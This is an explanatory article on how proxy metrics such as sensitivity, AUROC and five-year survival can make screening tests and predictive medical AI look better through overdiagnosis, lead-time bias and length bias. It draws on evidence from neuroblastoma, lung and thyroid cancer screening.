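# Proxy metrics and overdiagnosis in the evaluation of predictive medical AI

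## What are screening and predictive tests meant to do, and how are they scored?

Screening means testing people without symptoms to find disease early, as with mammography for breast cancer and colonoscopy for bowel cancer. Predictive medical AI is software that uses scans, laboratory values or health records to estimate how likely a person is to have or develop a disease, and developers intend much of it for screening. Researchers mostly judge this software, like other tests, by how accurately it detects disease. Patients, however, take tests to live longer or in better health. Some screening tests have detected disease well without helping the people who took them, and some of those people came to harm because doctors treated them for disease that would never have troubled them.

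Neuroblastoma, a cancer of infants and young children, is a well-documented case. About 90% of children who fall ill with it have raised levels of certain hormone breakdown products in their urine, and doctors cure about 90% of those diagnosed before the age of 18 months (Woods, 2021, *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines*). Testing every baby's urine therefore seemed an obvious idea. Kyoto began screening babies in 1973, and Japan extended the program nationwide in the mid-1980s. *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening* (Katanoda, 2016) cites a report from Kyoto that survival among neuroblastoma patients was 17.1% before screening and 72.2% after it.

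*Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (Schilling, Spix and colleagues, 2002) reports a German study that offered the test in 6 of the 16 states and used the other states as controls. The test found neuroblastoma in 149 of the 1,475,773 children screened, and another 55 were diagnosed after a negative result, so it caught 73% of the 204 cancers. Three of the 149 children had died, compared with 14 of the 55. Yet neuroblastoma killed 1.3 per 100,000 screened children and 1.2 per 100,000 children in the control states. Stage 4 disease, which has spread to distant parts of the body, was equally common in both groups.

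Longer follow-up produced similar results. In *Neuroblastoma Screening at 1 Year of Age*, Berthold, Spix and colleagues (2021) reported final figures of 15.7 cases per 100,000 births among screened children and 9.3 among controls, with all the excess cases in stages 1 to 3. There were 3.5 deaths per 100,000 births in the screened population and 3.8 in the control population, a difference well within the range expected by chance.

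Some Japanese data pointed the other way. One study group found 72% lower neuroblastoma mortality among screened children than among unscreened children. But only 10% of the children were unscreened, and Katanoda notes that they may have been more likely to die of other causes too. The group could not check this because the health ministry refused it access to death certificates. Neither the German study nor a similar one in Quebec was randomised, so some doubt remains, but data from after Japan halted the programme in 2003 make that doubt small. In *Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma*, Ioka, Inoue and colleagues (2016) found that diagnoses in Osaka infants under one rose from 27.7 per million in the late 1970s to 220.6 in the early 1990s, then fell to 27.5 in 2005–2009 with no increase in deaths.

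### From the test to the patient

A test helps patients through a series of steps: it produces a finding, a doctor weighs the finding with other evidence to make a diagnosis, the diagnosis guides the choice of treatment, and the treatment, if the patient receives it, may change the patient's health. *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues, 2012) describes this sequence and collects trials in which one of the steps failed. In one trial, doctors used positron emission tomography (PET), a scan that shows metabolically active tissue, to spare lung cancer patients an operation that could not help them. The scans identified such patients, but surgeons preferred to confirm the results by their usual operative staging, and just as many patients had their chests opened as without PET. In another, a faster laboratory test for the cause of respiratory infections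 did not speed up treatment because physicians waited for the slower bacterial results.

Finding more disease can also improve outcomes when effective treatment follows. Fluorescent-light cystoscopy detects more early bladder cancers than white-light cystoscopy, and in a trial that the same authors describe, surgeons treated the extra lesions and significantly fewer cancers came back.

Neuroblastoma screening failed at more than one step in this sequence. Woods explains that most of the tumours it found would have regressed by themselves or responded to surgery and mild chemotherapy whenever doctors found them, so treating them earlier did not help. The dangerous tumours either did not release the substances the test measured, grew too fast for a single test to catch, or resisted treatment even when small. A perfect test would have made no difference for these resistant tumours. *Defining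 the clinical pathway in Cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* (2016) notes more generally that a test with 99% accuracy may not improve anyone's health if no effective treatment exists.

A patient outcome is something that matters to the patient directly, such as death, disability, symptoms or the harms of treatment. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, which issues recommendations on preventive care, distinguishes these from intermediate outcomes, such as blood pressure or an early breast tumour that causes no symptoms. In its procedure manual, the Task Force counts sensitivity and specificity as neither, since they describe the test. Anything that researchers measure or optimise in place of a patient outcome is a proxy, which in a trial is called a surrogate endpoint. Proxies are often unavoidable, because deaths from a single cancer are rare and take years to accumulate, and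 trials of tests can need samples several orders of magnitude larger than trials of treatments. The Task Force does use intermediate outcomes when it has nothing better, but Wolff, Krist and colleagues (2018), in *Update on the Methods of the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force*, promise "great caution" whenever a recommendation depends on the link between intermediate and patient outcomes.

### The accuracy measures

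Suppose 10,000 people take a test for a disease that 100 of them have. The numbers are invented, but the proportions are realistic for screening.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the test | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people counted as diseased whom the test flags (90 of 100, or 90%). Specificity is the share of people counted as healthy whom the test leaves unflagged (9,405 of 9,900, or 95%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are counted as diseased (90 of 585, or about 15%). Even with this sensitivity and specificity, the test raises more than five false alarms for every true one, because healthy people far outnumber sick people. In a specialist clinic where 1,000 of 10,000 patients had the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity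 would give 900 true alarms and 450 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 67%.

The effect is extreme for rare diseases. The National Cancer Institute's *Neuroblastoma Screening (PDQ®)*, an evidence summary for health professionals, reports a specificity of about 99.9% for the better urine assays, and a positive predictive value of 52% in the Quebec project and 8.4% in the German one. A difference in specificity of less than 0.1 percentage points could produce a gap about this large. With roughly 14 cancers per 100,000 children and a sensitivity of 73%, a specificity of 99.9% yields a positive predictive value of about 9%, and a specificity of 99.99% yields about 50%.

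Many tests, and nearly all AI models, give a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose a threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The example above has 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 pairs of one diseased and one healthy person, so an AUROC of 0.90 would mean that the model ranks 891,000 of them correctly.

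AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it cannot show whether the model's probabilities are accurate. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but even a woman at extreme risk would then appear safe and miss the more extensive operation. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUROC is high enough to label a model "useful".

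They also require a threshold that reflects the harm of each kind of error. Clinicians often use 10% for ADNEX, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Doctors from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% (19 unnecessary operations per necessary one) to 40% (three for every two). The choice depends on how surgery affects patients, so the model's properties can't determine it.

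A test's accuracy can also improve with very little effect on patients' health. Suppose doctors treat 80% of the 90 people whom the imaginary test correctly flagged, and earlier treatment changes the course of the disease for one in ten of those treated. An average of 7.2 people would then benefit. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 95% would increase that to 7.6. If earlier treatment changes nothing, no one benefits, whatever the sensitivity.

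### Who decides what counts as disease

All these measures depend on already knowing who is ill. The procedure that decides this is the reference standard, for example a pathologist's reading of a biopsy. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (2021), a comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, equates it with what AI researchers call "ground truth". That term can suggest more certainty than the standard provides. According to the comment, opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators determine what qualifies, and where no agreed gold standard exists, the reference may itself be a proxy that correlates highly with the clinical outcome. The comment adds that researchers who compare a model with something weaker than such a proxy should report only agreement, not accuracy.

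A label is the answer recorded for a single case. In supervised learning, the method behind most medical AI, developers assemble thousands of cases, such as mammograms, and label each one "cancer" or "no cancer". The model produces a score for each case, and a training algorithm repeatedly measures the gap between the scores and the labels and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. Researchers then run the finished model on cases it has not seen, ideally from another hospital or a later period, and compute sensitivity, specificity and AUROC against those cases' labels. Both training and testing therefore depend on the labels. The choice of label shapes what the model learns to recognise, and patients' later outcomes affect either step only if the labels include them.

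Three kinds of system recur in medical AI, and the label means something different in each:

- **Detection of disease present now.** The software marks a suspicious area on a mammogram or a polyp on a colonoscopy video, and the label usually comes from a biopsy or an expert's reading.
- **Prediction of a future diagnosis.** A breast cancer risk model, for instance, estimates who will receive a diagnosis in the coming years. The label is an entry in a later medical record, so it depends on who went for testing in the meantime as well as on who fell ill.
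- **Warning of deterioration.** Hospital software of this type watches patients who are already under care and raises an alarm when it calculates a high risk of, say, sepsis in the next hours. The label is an event or a set of recorded criteria, and the alarm is of use only if it reaches staff while they can still do something that they were not already doing.

### Overdiagnosis, false positives and overtreatment

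A false positive is an alarm in a person who does not have the disease. The table above contains 495 of them. False positives are a real burden, although doctors do eventually recognise the error. In neuroblastoma screening, doctors often had to follow infants with false positives for a long time before they could tell the parents that there was no cancer.

Overdiagnosis is the correct diagnosis of a disease that would never have caused the person symptoms or death. Bulliard and Chiolero (2015), in *Screening and overdiagnosis*, tie the concept to the patient's lifetime, so it covers a tumour that doesn't grow, one that shrinks, or one that grows so slowly that the patient dies of something else first. In the table, overdiagnosed people are counted among the 90 true positives, which raises sensitivity and positive predictive value.

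Schilling and colleagues estimated about 7 overdiagnosed children per 100,000 screened, with a confidence interval from 4.6 to 9.2. Among all the children screened, that amounts to roughly 100 of the 149 cancers found. Excluding the overdiagnosed children lowers the test's sensitivity from 73% to a little under 50%.

Putting more weight on specificity, a common remedy, therefore helps less than it seems to. *Guiding principles for the responsible development of artificial intelligence tools for healthcare* (Badal, Lee and Esserman, 2023) describes overdiagnosis as a consequence of "favoring sensitivity over specificity". A stricter threshold may well reduce the number of harmless tumours found, but specificity doesn't measure that reduction, because it is calculated only from people whom the reference standard counts as healthy, and people with harmless but genuine cancers are not counted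 as healthy. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* (Moynihan, Henry and Moons, 2014) traces the problem to how tests are evaluated. Researchers usually measure how well a test separates presence from absence of a disease, rather than how well it identifies the stages that matter clinically.

Overtreatment concerns what doctors do after the diagnosis. *How to conduct research on overdiagnosis* (Brodersen, 2017) includes under this term both the treatment of overdiagnosed conditions and treatment that does not work. A patient with a dangerous cancer who receives a useless drug is therefore overtreated without being overdiagnosed. A man whose doctors only monitor his harmless prostate tumour is overdiagnosed but has not yet been treated, though he still has the worry and the repeated tests. In practice, overdiagnosis tends to lead to overtreatment. The National Cancer Institute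 lists deaths from complications of treatment among the harms of screening for neuroblastoma.

Doctors can rarely tell which patients have been overdiagnosed. A harmless tumour and a dangerous one may look the same at diagnosis, so clinicians manage all screen-detected conditions equally, as *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* (2025) reports. Once they have treated the patient, nobody can observe what the tumour would have done if left alone. A patient who is well ten years later may be well because of the treatment or may never have needed it, but will usually credit the treatment. Hofmann (2017), in *On the Social Construction of Overdiagnosis*, calls this the core of the problem. Some Japanese doctors were an exception, because they watched small neuroblastomas without treating them and saw them regress. Otherwise the evidence comes from comparing groups. In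 Germany, for example, screened children had more cancers than unscreened children but did not have fewer advanced cancers later.

The number of cases detected is therefore a risky target. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Breast screening had a version of this problem. Badal and colleagues recall that the field once treated finding more stage 0 tumours (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts or lobules) as a sign of success. Many of those tumours turned out never to progress, and finding more of them brought no matching fall in invasive cancer. The field has since moved towards counting late-stage cancers and deaths averted, but some AI tools that predict breast cancer risk still give stage 0 and invasive tumours the same label.

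## How can earlier and more frequent detection raise accuracy without helping anyone?

Doctors often judge screening by five-year survival, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. Screening can raise this figure a great deal without delaying any deaths. Some of the mechanisms that raise survival also raise sensitivity and positive predictive value, which developers report for AI systems.

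### How survival rises while deaths stay the same

The National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers* gives the example of a man with a persistent cough who learns at 67 that he has lung cancer and dies of it at 70. Among patients like him, five-year survival is 0%. If a scan had found the cancer when he was 60 and he had still died at 70, five-year survival among such patients would be 100%. He would have lived no longer, but would have known about the cancer for ten years instead of three. The seven years between the two diagnoses are the lead time, and the resulting rise in the survival rate is called lead-time bias.

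Lead time also exaggerates real benefits. If treatment at 60 had kept the man alive until 72, he would have gained two years, but his survival after diagnosis would have risen by nine years, from three to twelve. Donald Berry, a biostatistician, told the institute about an oncologist who was sure that mammography had "done wonders", because his breast cancer patients used to die within five years and now came back healthy after fifteen. Berry told him that lead time could explain the whole difference.

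Overdiagnosis raises the survival rate in a different way, by adding patients who were never going to die of the disease. Suppose 1,000 people have a progressive cancer and 400 of them (40%) are alive five years after diagnosis. Screening then finds 2,000 more people whose cancers would never have harmed them, and all of them are alive five years later. The survival rate is now 2,400 out of 3,000, or 80%, although the same 600 people have died. The institute presents this as a worst case, but adding only 200 overdiagnosed patients would still raise the rate from 40% to 50%.

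The extra cases also make the mix of stages look better. If 55 of 100 cancers are early and 45 late, adding 80 harmless early ones makes 135 of 180 early, or 75%, but there are still 45 late cancers. *Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer* (Oke, Brown and colleagues, 2023) reports that 55% of American breast cancers were early-stage before mammography became widespread and 75% were afterward, while the incidence of late-stage disease stayed about the same.

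Length bias arises because slow-growing tumours spend longer detectable but symptomless, so a periodic test is more likely to catch them than fast-growing ones. Suppose that 100 fast tumours and 100 slow ones arise in a population every year, and that the fast ones are detectable for one year before symptoms and the slow ones for four. At any moment the population contains 100 detectable fast tumours and 400 slow ones. A perfect test given to everyone on one day would therefore find 80% slow tumours, although only half of all new tumours are slow. If 90% of patients with slow tumours and 30% of those with fast ones survive five years, regardless of when doctors find the tumours, survival is 60% among patients diagnosed from symptoms and 78% among those diagnosed by the test. The gap remains even if we measure everyone's survival from the onset of symptoms, which removes the effect of lead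 time.

Stage migration can improve survival rates at every stage without changing who lives. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with early cancer survive, and 20 of 100 with late cancer. A better scan then reveals small metastases in 20 of the "early" patients, 8 of whom will survive, and doctors reclassify these 20 as late. Survival rises from 80% to 90% (72 of 80) in the early group and from 20% to 23% (28 of 120) in the late group, although the same 100 patients survive.

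| | Old scan | Better scan |
|---|---|---|
| Early stage | 80 of 100 survive (80%) | 72 of 80 survive (90%) |
| Late stage | 20 of 100 survive (20%) | 28 of 120 survive (23%) |
| All patients | 100 of 200 survive (50%) | 100 of 200 survive (50%) |

The patients who moved had worse prospects than the average early patient but better prospects than the average late one, so both averages rose. Alvan Feinstein and colleagues found this effect among lung cancer patients and named it the Will Rogers phenomenon. *The Will Rogers phenomenon, breast cancer and race* traces the name to the humorist's joke that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. The problem still arises in lung cancer surgery. An American College of Surgeons standard requires surgeons at accredited hospitals to take lymph nodes from several areas of the chest for examination. *What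 Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* (2026) argues that more thorough examination would raise measured survival within each stage whether or not it helped anyone, and that registry studies used to justify the standard compare survival within stages. Comparing survival among all patients together avoids this particular bias.

### The case against five-year survival

In a 2007 advertisement, Rudy Giuliani, then running for US president, said that his chance of surviving prostate cancer was 82% in the United States and would have been only 44% in England. Yet prostate cancer killed about 26 men per 100,000 in the United States and about 27 per 100,000 in Britain, according to Scientific American's *Knowing Your Chances*. American doctors used the PSA test, a blood test for prostate-specific antigen, much more widely, so they diagnosed many cancers earlier and many others that would never have caused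 symptoms.

Higher survival among patients whose cancer is found early doesn't show that treatment works, because the same pattern can appear when treatment does nothing. *Cancer Survival Rates Are Misleading* (Downey, 2025) simulates a cancer for which no treatment works. The simulated tumours spend about six years at each stage, and doctors are more likely to find them at the later stages. Five-year survival was 95% for tumours found while localised, 72% after regional spread and 17% after distant spread, close to the real American figures for colon cancer of 91%, 74% and 16%. The simulation had seven adjustable parameters and few numbers to match, so the close fit is not evidence about colon cancer itself, for which treatment does work.

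He also explains why the table is a poor guide to what would have happened to one person. Suppose someone was diagnosed in 2020 with a cancer that had already spread widely, and died in 2022. If the cancer took ten years to spread, finding it early would have meant finding it in 2010, so whether the person would have been alive in 2025 depends on survival over 15 years. It also depends on survival among people with dangerous tumours, but the 91% includes people whose tumours would not have killed them.

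Researchers disagree about whether survival is useful for tracking progress against cancer over decades. Gigerenzer and Wegwarth (2013), in *Five year survival rates can mislead*, cite an analysis of the 20 most common solid tumours, which found zero correlation between changes in survival and changes in mortality over 50 years. Maruvka, Tang and Michor (2014), in *On the Validity of Using Increases in 5-Year Survival Rates*, reply that mortality also depends on how many people get cancer. For instance, American deaths from non-Hodgkin lymphoma rose from 5.6 to 7.9 per 100,000 between 1975 and 2000, but incidence rose much faster, from 11 to 20. When they divided mortality by incidence, falls in this ratio correlated with increases in survival (−0.55 in the United States, and stronger in most of the Nordic data).

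Overdiagnosis could also produce that correlation, since it raises survival and lowers the number of deaths per diagnosis. Maruvka and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for cancers whose incidence had not risen, and the correlation mostly held. This is decent evidence that some of the long-run improvement is real, though overdiagnosis can occur even with stable incidence if the true amount of disease is falling. Survival is still an unreliable measure of screening, because the improvement may come from better treatment of cancers that patients noticed themselves.

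Survival works well as a measure in a randomised trial of treatment, where patients in both groups have already been diagnosed and their survival is timed from the same kind of starting point. Screening changes who is diagnosed and when, and therefore whose survival is measured and from what point. To judge screening, researchers need to count deaths among everyone offered the test and everyone in a comparison group, whether or not they are ever diagnosed.

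Many doctors don't make this distinction. Gigerenzer and Wegwarth describe a survey of 412 American primary care physicians in which 76% thought that better five-year survival proves that a screening test saves lives, and 47% thought that finding more cancers proves it. Governments also use five-year survival as a target. The UK government's *National Cancer Plan for England* aims for 75% of patients to survive five years or more by 2035, up from around 60% according to LSHTM's *New cancer plan aims for 75% five-year survival in England*. Better treatment could achieve this, but so could adding 60 overdiagnosed patients for every 100 patients diagnosed now, which wouldn't reduce deaths.

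### Sensitivity and positive predictive value

A screening programme can't biopsy everyone with a negative result, so it usually waits to see which cancers the test missed. It counts interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one, as missed. With S screen-detected cancers and I interval cancers, sensitivity is S/(S + I). *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, an evaluation of how radiologists read mammograms, uses this method. In one group, screening detected 3,399 cancers and another 724 appeared within three years of the screen, so sensitivity was 3,399/4,123, or 82.4%.

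Now suppose a more sensitive test finds d additional cancers, all of them overdiagnosed. Sensitivity becomes (S + d)/(S + d + I). The increase is

(S + d)/(S + d + I) − S/(S + I) = dI / [(S + I)(S + d + I)],

which is positive whenever the old test missed anything. Positive predictive value rises as well if the number of false positives, F, stays the same, because S/(S + F) becomes (S + d)/(S + d + F). The table shows both effects for 10,000 people.

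| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers | 60 | 100 |
| Of these, overdiagnosed | 0 | 40 |
| Interval cancers | 20 | 20 |
| False positives | 240 | 240 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 83% |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 29% |
| Specificity | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The new test scores better on two measures and no worse on the third, yet it misses the same 20 dangerous cancers and gives 40 more people a diagnosis they did not need. It could also produce up to 160 more false alarms without its positive predictive value falling below the old test's 20%.

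This happens because a harmless cancer that the test finds is added to S, but one that it misses never causes symptoms and so is never added to I. Measured this way, every test has 100% sensitivity for harmless cancers.

Adding harmless cancers to a test set can also raise AUROC, even if the model gets no better at ranking dangerous ones. AUROC is the share of healthy people whom the model ranks below a diseased case, averaged over all diseased cases. If a model has an AUROC of 0.85 on 80 dangerous cancers, and the test set gains 40 harmless ones that the model ranks above 97% of healthy people on average, the overall AUROC is (80 × 0.85 + 40 × 0.97)/120 = 0.89. Harmless cancers that the model ranks poorly would lower it. But if doctors only biopsy people with high scores, the harmless cancers that get labeled as cancer will mostly be those that the model ranks highly.

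The incidence method avoids this asymmetry. It compares the number of interval cancers, I, with the number of cancers expected in the same people without screening, E, and defines sensitivity as 1 − I/E. Screen-detected cancers don't enter the formula, so overdiagnosis can't inflate the sensitivity estimate. Toyoda, Nakayama and colleagues (2008), in *Sensitivity and specificity of lung cancer screening using chest low-dose computed tomography*, applied both methods to lung screening in Osaka.

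| | Found by screening | Interval cancers | Expected without screening | S/(S + I) | 1 − I/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-dose CT | 40 | 5 | 24.4 | 88.9% | 79.5% |
| Chest X-ray | 29 | 8 | 59.3 | 78.3% | 86.5% |

CT looks better than X-ray by the usual method but worse by the incidence method. Neither difference was statistically significant, because there were so few interval cancers, and the CT group contained heavier smokers, so these results don't prove that X-ray is better. Among non-smokers, CT found 13 cancers where Toyoda and colleagues expected 1.7, and its measured sensitivity was 100%. Some of the 13 may have been dangerous cancers found early, but an excess that large suggests overdiagnosis.

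*Sensitivity of latex agglutination faecal occult blood test in the Florence District* found a similar gap in bowel screening, with one-year sensitivity of 91.6% by the usual method and 82.9% by the incidence method. European guidelines still recommend the usual method, according to *Future Prospects of Colorectal Cancer Screening*. That method can overstate sensitivity, particularly in a first round, when slow-growing cancers have had years to build up. A practical drawback of the incidence method is that it requires an estimate of how much cancer there would have been without screening, and people who attend may differ from the general population.

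### When another cause of death comes first

Overdiagnosis also includes detecting progressive tumours in people who die of something else before symptoms appear. *Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes* describes these as cases where the lead time exceeds the time from the screening diagnosis to death.

A simple model shows how much this matters. After a test finds a tumour, two things could happen in the absence of screening. The disease could surface, at a constant rate λ per year, or the person could die of another cause, at a constant rate μ. The chance that neither has happened by time t is e^(−(λ+μ)t). Multiplying this by μ, the rate of death at that moment, and adding up over all future times gives the probability that death comes first:

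∫₀^∞ μe^(−(λ+μ)t) dt = μ/(λ + μ).

The average time to symptoms is 1/λ. With μ = 0.05 and an average of 5 years to symptoms, λ is 0.2 and the share overdiagnosed, μ/(λ + μ), is 0.05/0.25, or 20%. If a new test finds disease an average of 15 years before symptoms, λ is about 0.067 and the share rises to 43%. All of these tumours are progressive, so making a model detect disease earlier may increase overdiagnosis even if the model never flags an indolent tumour.

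The formula assumes that the two rates are constant and independent of each other. Baker (2024), in *Quantifying Overdiagnosis for Multicancer Detection Tests*, explains that under a constant rate of surfacing, the remaining time to symptoms has the same distribution whether the test catches a tumour on the first day it is detectable or years later. This simplifies the mathematics, but tumours that have grown for longer are probably closer to causing symptoms. Death rates also rise with age, so a constant μ set at today's rate understates overdiagnosis when lead times are long. The formula also leaves out indolent disease. If a share q of the detected tumours would never surface, total overdiagnosis becomes q + (1 − q)μ/(λ + μ). With q at 10% and an average of 5 years to symptoms, overdiagnosis in the example above rises from 20% to 28%.

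In estimates for real cancers, overdiagnosis also rises with lead time. *Impact of patients' age and comorbidities on prostate cancer overdiagnosis* calculated the probability of overdiagnosis for 1,070 patients under different assumed lead times. The median probability was 7.1% for a lead time of 5 years, 26.6% for 10 years and 41.3% for 15 years. Among patients with a life expectancy of ten years or less, the probability was 46% even with a 5-year lead time.

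Age has a large effect because it changes μ. *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis* (Brentnall, Rebolj and colleagues, 2026) combined data from a British trial of a single PSA test with English death rates. It projected that 16% of men whose cancer was found by the test at age 50 would not have been diagnosed within 15 years without it, compared with 32% at age 70 and 58% at age 80. These projections assume the same lead times at every age. If lead times are shorter in younger men, as other analyses suggest, the true difference between ages is greater.

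Ryser and colleagues (2022) estimated both routes to overdiagnosis in breast cancer for American women screened every two years from age 50 to 74. I.M. Matters (2022) reports their total as 15.4% of screen-detected cancers, with 6.1 percentage points from indolent tumours and 9.3 from progressive tumours in women who would have died of something else first. The split is uncertain, with an interval of 0.2% to 20.1% for the indolent part. According to Medicine Matters, the total rose from 11.5% at a first screen at age 50 to 23.6% at a last screen at 74.

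### Testing more often

More frequent testing can raise measured sensitivity even if the test stays the same, because interval cancers have less time to appear. The Florence study found 65 screen-detected cancers, 6 interval cancers within one year and 16 within two. The usual method gives a sensitivity of about 92% for one year and 80% for two.

Frequent tests also catch lesions that would have disappeared without treatment. Suppose a lesion is detectable for a time s and then regresses, and people take a test every T. If the lesion appears at a random point in the schedule and the test never misses a lesion that is present, the chance of catching it is s/T when s is shorter than T, and 1 otherwise. A lesion that lasts six months has a 25% chance of detection with a test every two years, 50% with a yearly test and 100% with a test every six months. Going from two-yearly to six-monthly tests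 would quadruple the number of these diagnoses, none of which could help the patient. Software that continuously analyses health records or wearable data has an interval close to zero, so it could catch nearly all the temporary abnormalities it can recognise.

The same formula applies to dangerous tumours that pass quickly from detectable to symptomatic, and for them a shorter interval is an advantage. Slow tumours that stay detectable for longer than T would be found anyway, so fast tumours make up a larger share of the extra cases found by more frequent testing, and length bias weakens. This may be why Ryser and colleagues found no increase in the share overdiagnosed when they modelled yearly instead of two-yearly mammograms. The share was 14.6% with yearly screening and 15.4% with two-yearly screening, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates not as high as estimated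 previously*. However, *A Bayesian approach for fitting semi-Markov mixture models of cancer latency* (Morsomme, Ryser and colleagues, 2024) describes models of this type in detail, and in them indolent tumours stay detectable indefinitely. Because no tumours regress, these models leave out the extra diagnoses that regression would cause.

False positives accumulate with every round of screening. If specificity is 98.5% and the rounds are independent, about 14% of healthy people (1 − 0.985^10) will have at least one false alarm over ten rounds, and 26% will over twenty. Real rounds are not independent. Someone whose anatomy causes one false alarm may have several, so the false alarms may fall on fewer people. Specificity can also improve once radiologists have earlier images for comparison. In Osaka, the specificity of CT was 91.0% at a first screen and 95.7% at later ones.

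### When earlier detection does help

Downey lists three conditions for finding a cancer early to be worthwhile: the cancer would otherwise have caused illness or death, treatment can prevent that, and the benefits outweigh the costs of the additional screening. Treatment must also work better early than late, because otherwise doctors could wait for symptoms and do just as well. Morsomme and colleagues point out that even frequent screening hardly brings the diagnosis forward if a tumour is detectable only briefly before it causes symptoms, while overdiagnosis becomes more likely if the tumour is detectable for very long.

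Some cancers meet these conditions often enough for screening to reduce deaths. The National Cancer Institute gives cervical, colorectal, lung and breast cancer as examples where trials have shown this. Programmes that prevent deaths usually also cause overdiagnosis. *Mammography*, a set of recommendations on what to tell women about breast screening, cites estimates from the Euroscreen group of European researchers that, for every 1,000 women screened from age 50 to 69, screening prevents 7 to 9 deaths from breast cancer and overdiagnoses 4 women. Another 170 have at least one false alarm that doctors resolve without an invasive procedure, and 30 have one that leads to an invasive procedure such as a biopsy.

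The new test in the earlier table could also be part of a useful screening programme. If earlier treatment prevented 6 deaths among the 60 people whose progressive cancers the test found, the programme would also overdiagnose 40 people and cause 240 false alarms, and the test's sensitivity would still be 83%.

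## What did screening trials find when they counted deaths?

Several large studies have counted deaths among everyone offered a screening test and everyone in a comparison group. Screening saved lives in some studies, but in others the screened group had many more diagnoses and just as many deaths.

### More diagnoses, as many deaths

Like the German study, one in Quebec tested infants for neuroblastoma. The province already collected newborns' urine to look for inherited metabolic disorders, so between 1989 and 1994 researchers could also test it for neuroblastoma, at three weeks of age and again at six months. Woods, who led the study, reports that doctors diagnosed 118 cases among roughly 500,000 children, where 54.5 were expected. The number of children who fell ill after their first birthday did not decrease, even though it should have if the extra cases had been dangerous cancers caught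 early. By the age of nine, neuroblastoma had killed 4.8 per 100,000 children in Quebec and between 3.3 and 5.3 per 100,000 in the unscreened comparison areas.

*Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan*, a cohort study, had a more hopeful result, with 8.1 cases per million per year among screened children aged one to four and 17.9 among unscreened children. But between six months and one year of age, screened children had 326 cases per million per year, against 67 among unscreened children. Per million children, screening was therefore associated with about 130 extra diagnoses in that half-year and about 39 fewer over the next four years. Parents chose whether to take part, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. After Japan stopped screening, Katanoda, Hayashi and colleagues (2009), in *Secular Trends in Neuroblastoma Mortality*, found no significant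 increase in deaths up to 2006. Deaths before the age of two did appear to rise, and the follow-up was short, but the later Osaka data showed no increase either.

North America had nearly adopted the test without a trial. Woods cites an estimate that, between 1989 and 2002, waiting for the Quebec results spared 9,200 children in the United States and Canada from unnecessary treatment and another 5,000 from false positives.

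The Mayo Lung Project, a randomised trial, produced a similar result in adults. In the 1970s, the Mayo Clinic enrolled 9,211 male smokers whose initial tests had shown no lung cancer. It offered 4,618 of them a chest X-ray and a check of their phlegm for cancer cells every four months for six years, and advised the other 4,593 to have the same tests once a year. By July 1983, doctors had diagnosed lung cancer in 206 men in the first group and 160 in the second. *Lung Cancer Mortality in the Mayo Lung Project* (Marcus, Bergstralh and colleagues, 2000) gives five-year survival for these patients as 35% in the first group and 19% in the second. By the end of 1996, though, lung cancer had killed 337 of the men offered tests every four months and 303 of the others.

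The 34 extra deaths may well be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a 5% reduction in lung cancer mortality to a 30% increase, so if frequent testing helped at all, it probably didn't help much. However, many men in the comparison group also had X-rays, so the trial compared frequent testing with occasional testing and doesn't show how either compares with no testing.

A later follow-up, published in the Journal of the National Cancer Institute in 2006, found 585 cancers in the intensively tested group and 500 in the other, so the gap had grown from 46 to 85. If the tests had only brought diagnoses forward, the comparison group should have caught up after the testing stopped. Overdiagnosis during the programme could leave a lasting gap, but it isn't clear why the gap would widen years afterwards. In an accompanying editorial, the doctor Edward Patz accepted that overdiagnosis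 had occurred but said it was uncertain why the gap had grown. The intensively tested group may by chance have included more men with dangerous cancers. That would fit the extra deaths and mean that fewer than 85 men were overdiagnosed.

### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea has no comparable trial of thyroid screening, only national statistics. The national cancer screening programme it launched in 1999 did not include thyroid cancer, but cheap ultrasound scans of the neck became widespread. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2021) reports that age-adjusted yearly diagnoses rose from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 63.4 in 2012.

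Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, found that new cases in Korea rose from 15,943 in 2006 to 44,174 in 2012, while deaths rose only from 322 to 358. The richest fifth of Koreans had the most screening and the most diagnoses, but the poorest fifth had the highest death rate. For lung cancer and stroke, which are harder to overdiagnose, richer people had fewer diagnoses as well as fewer deaths.

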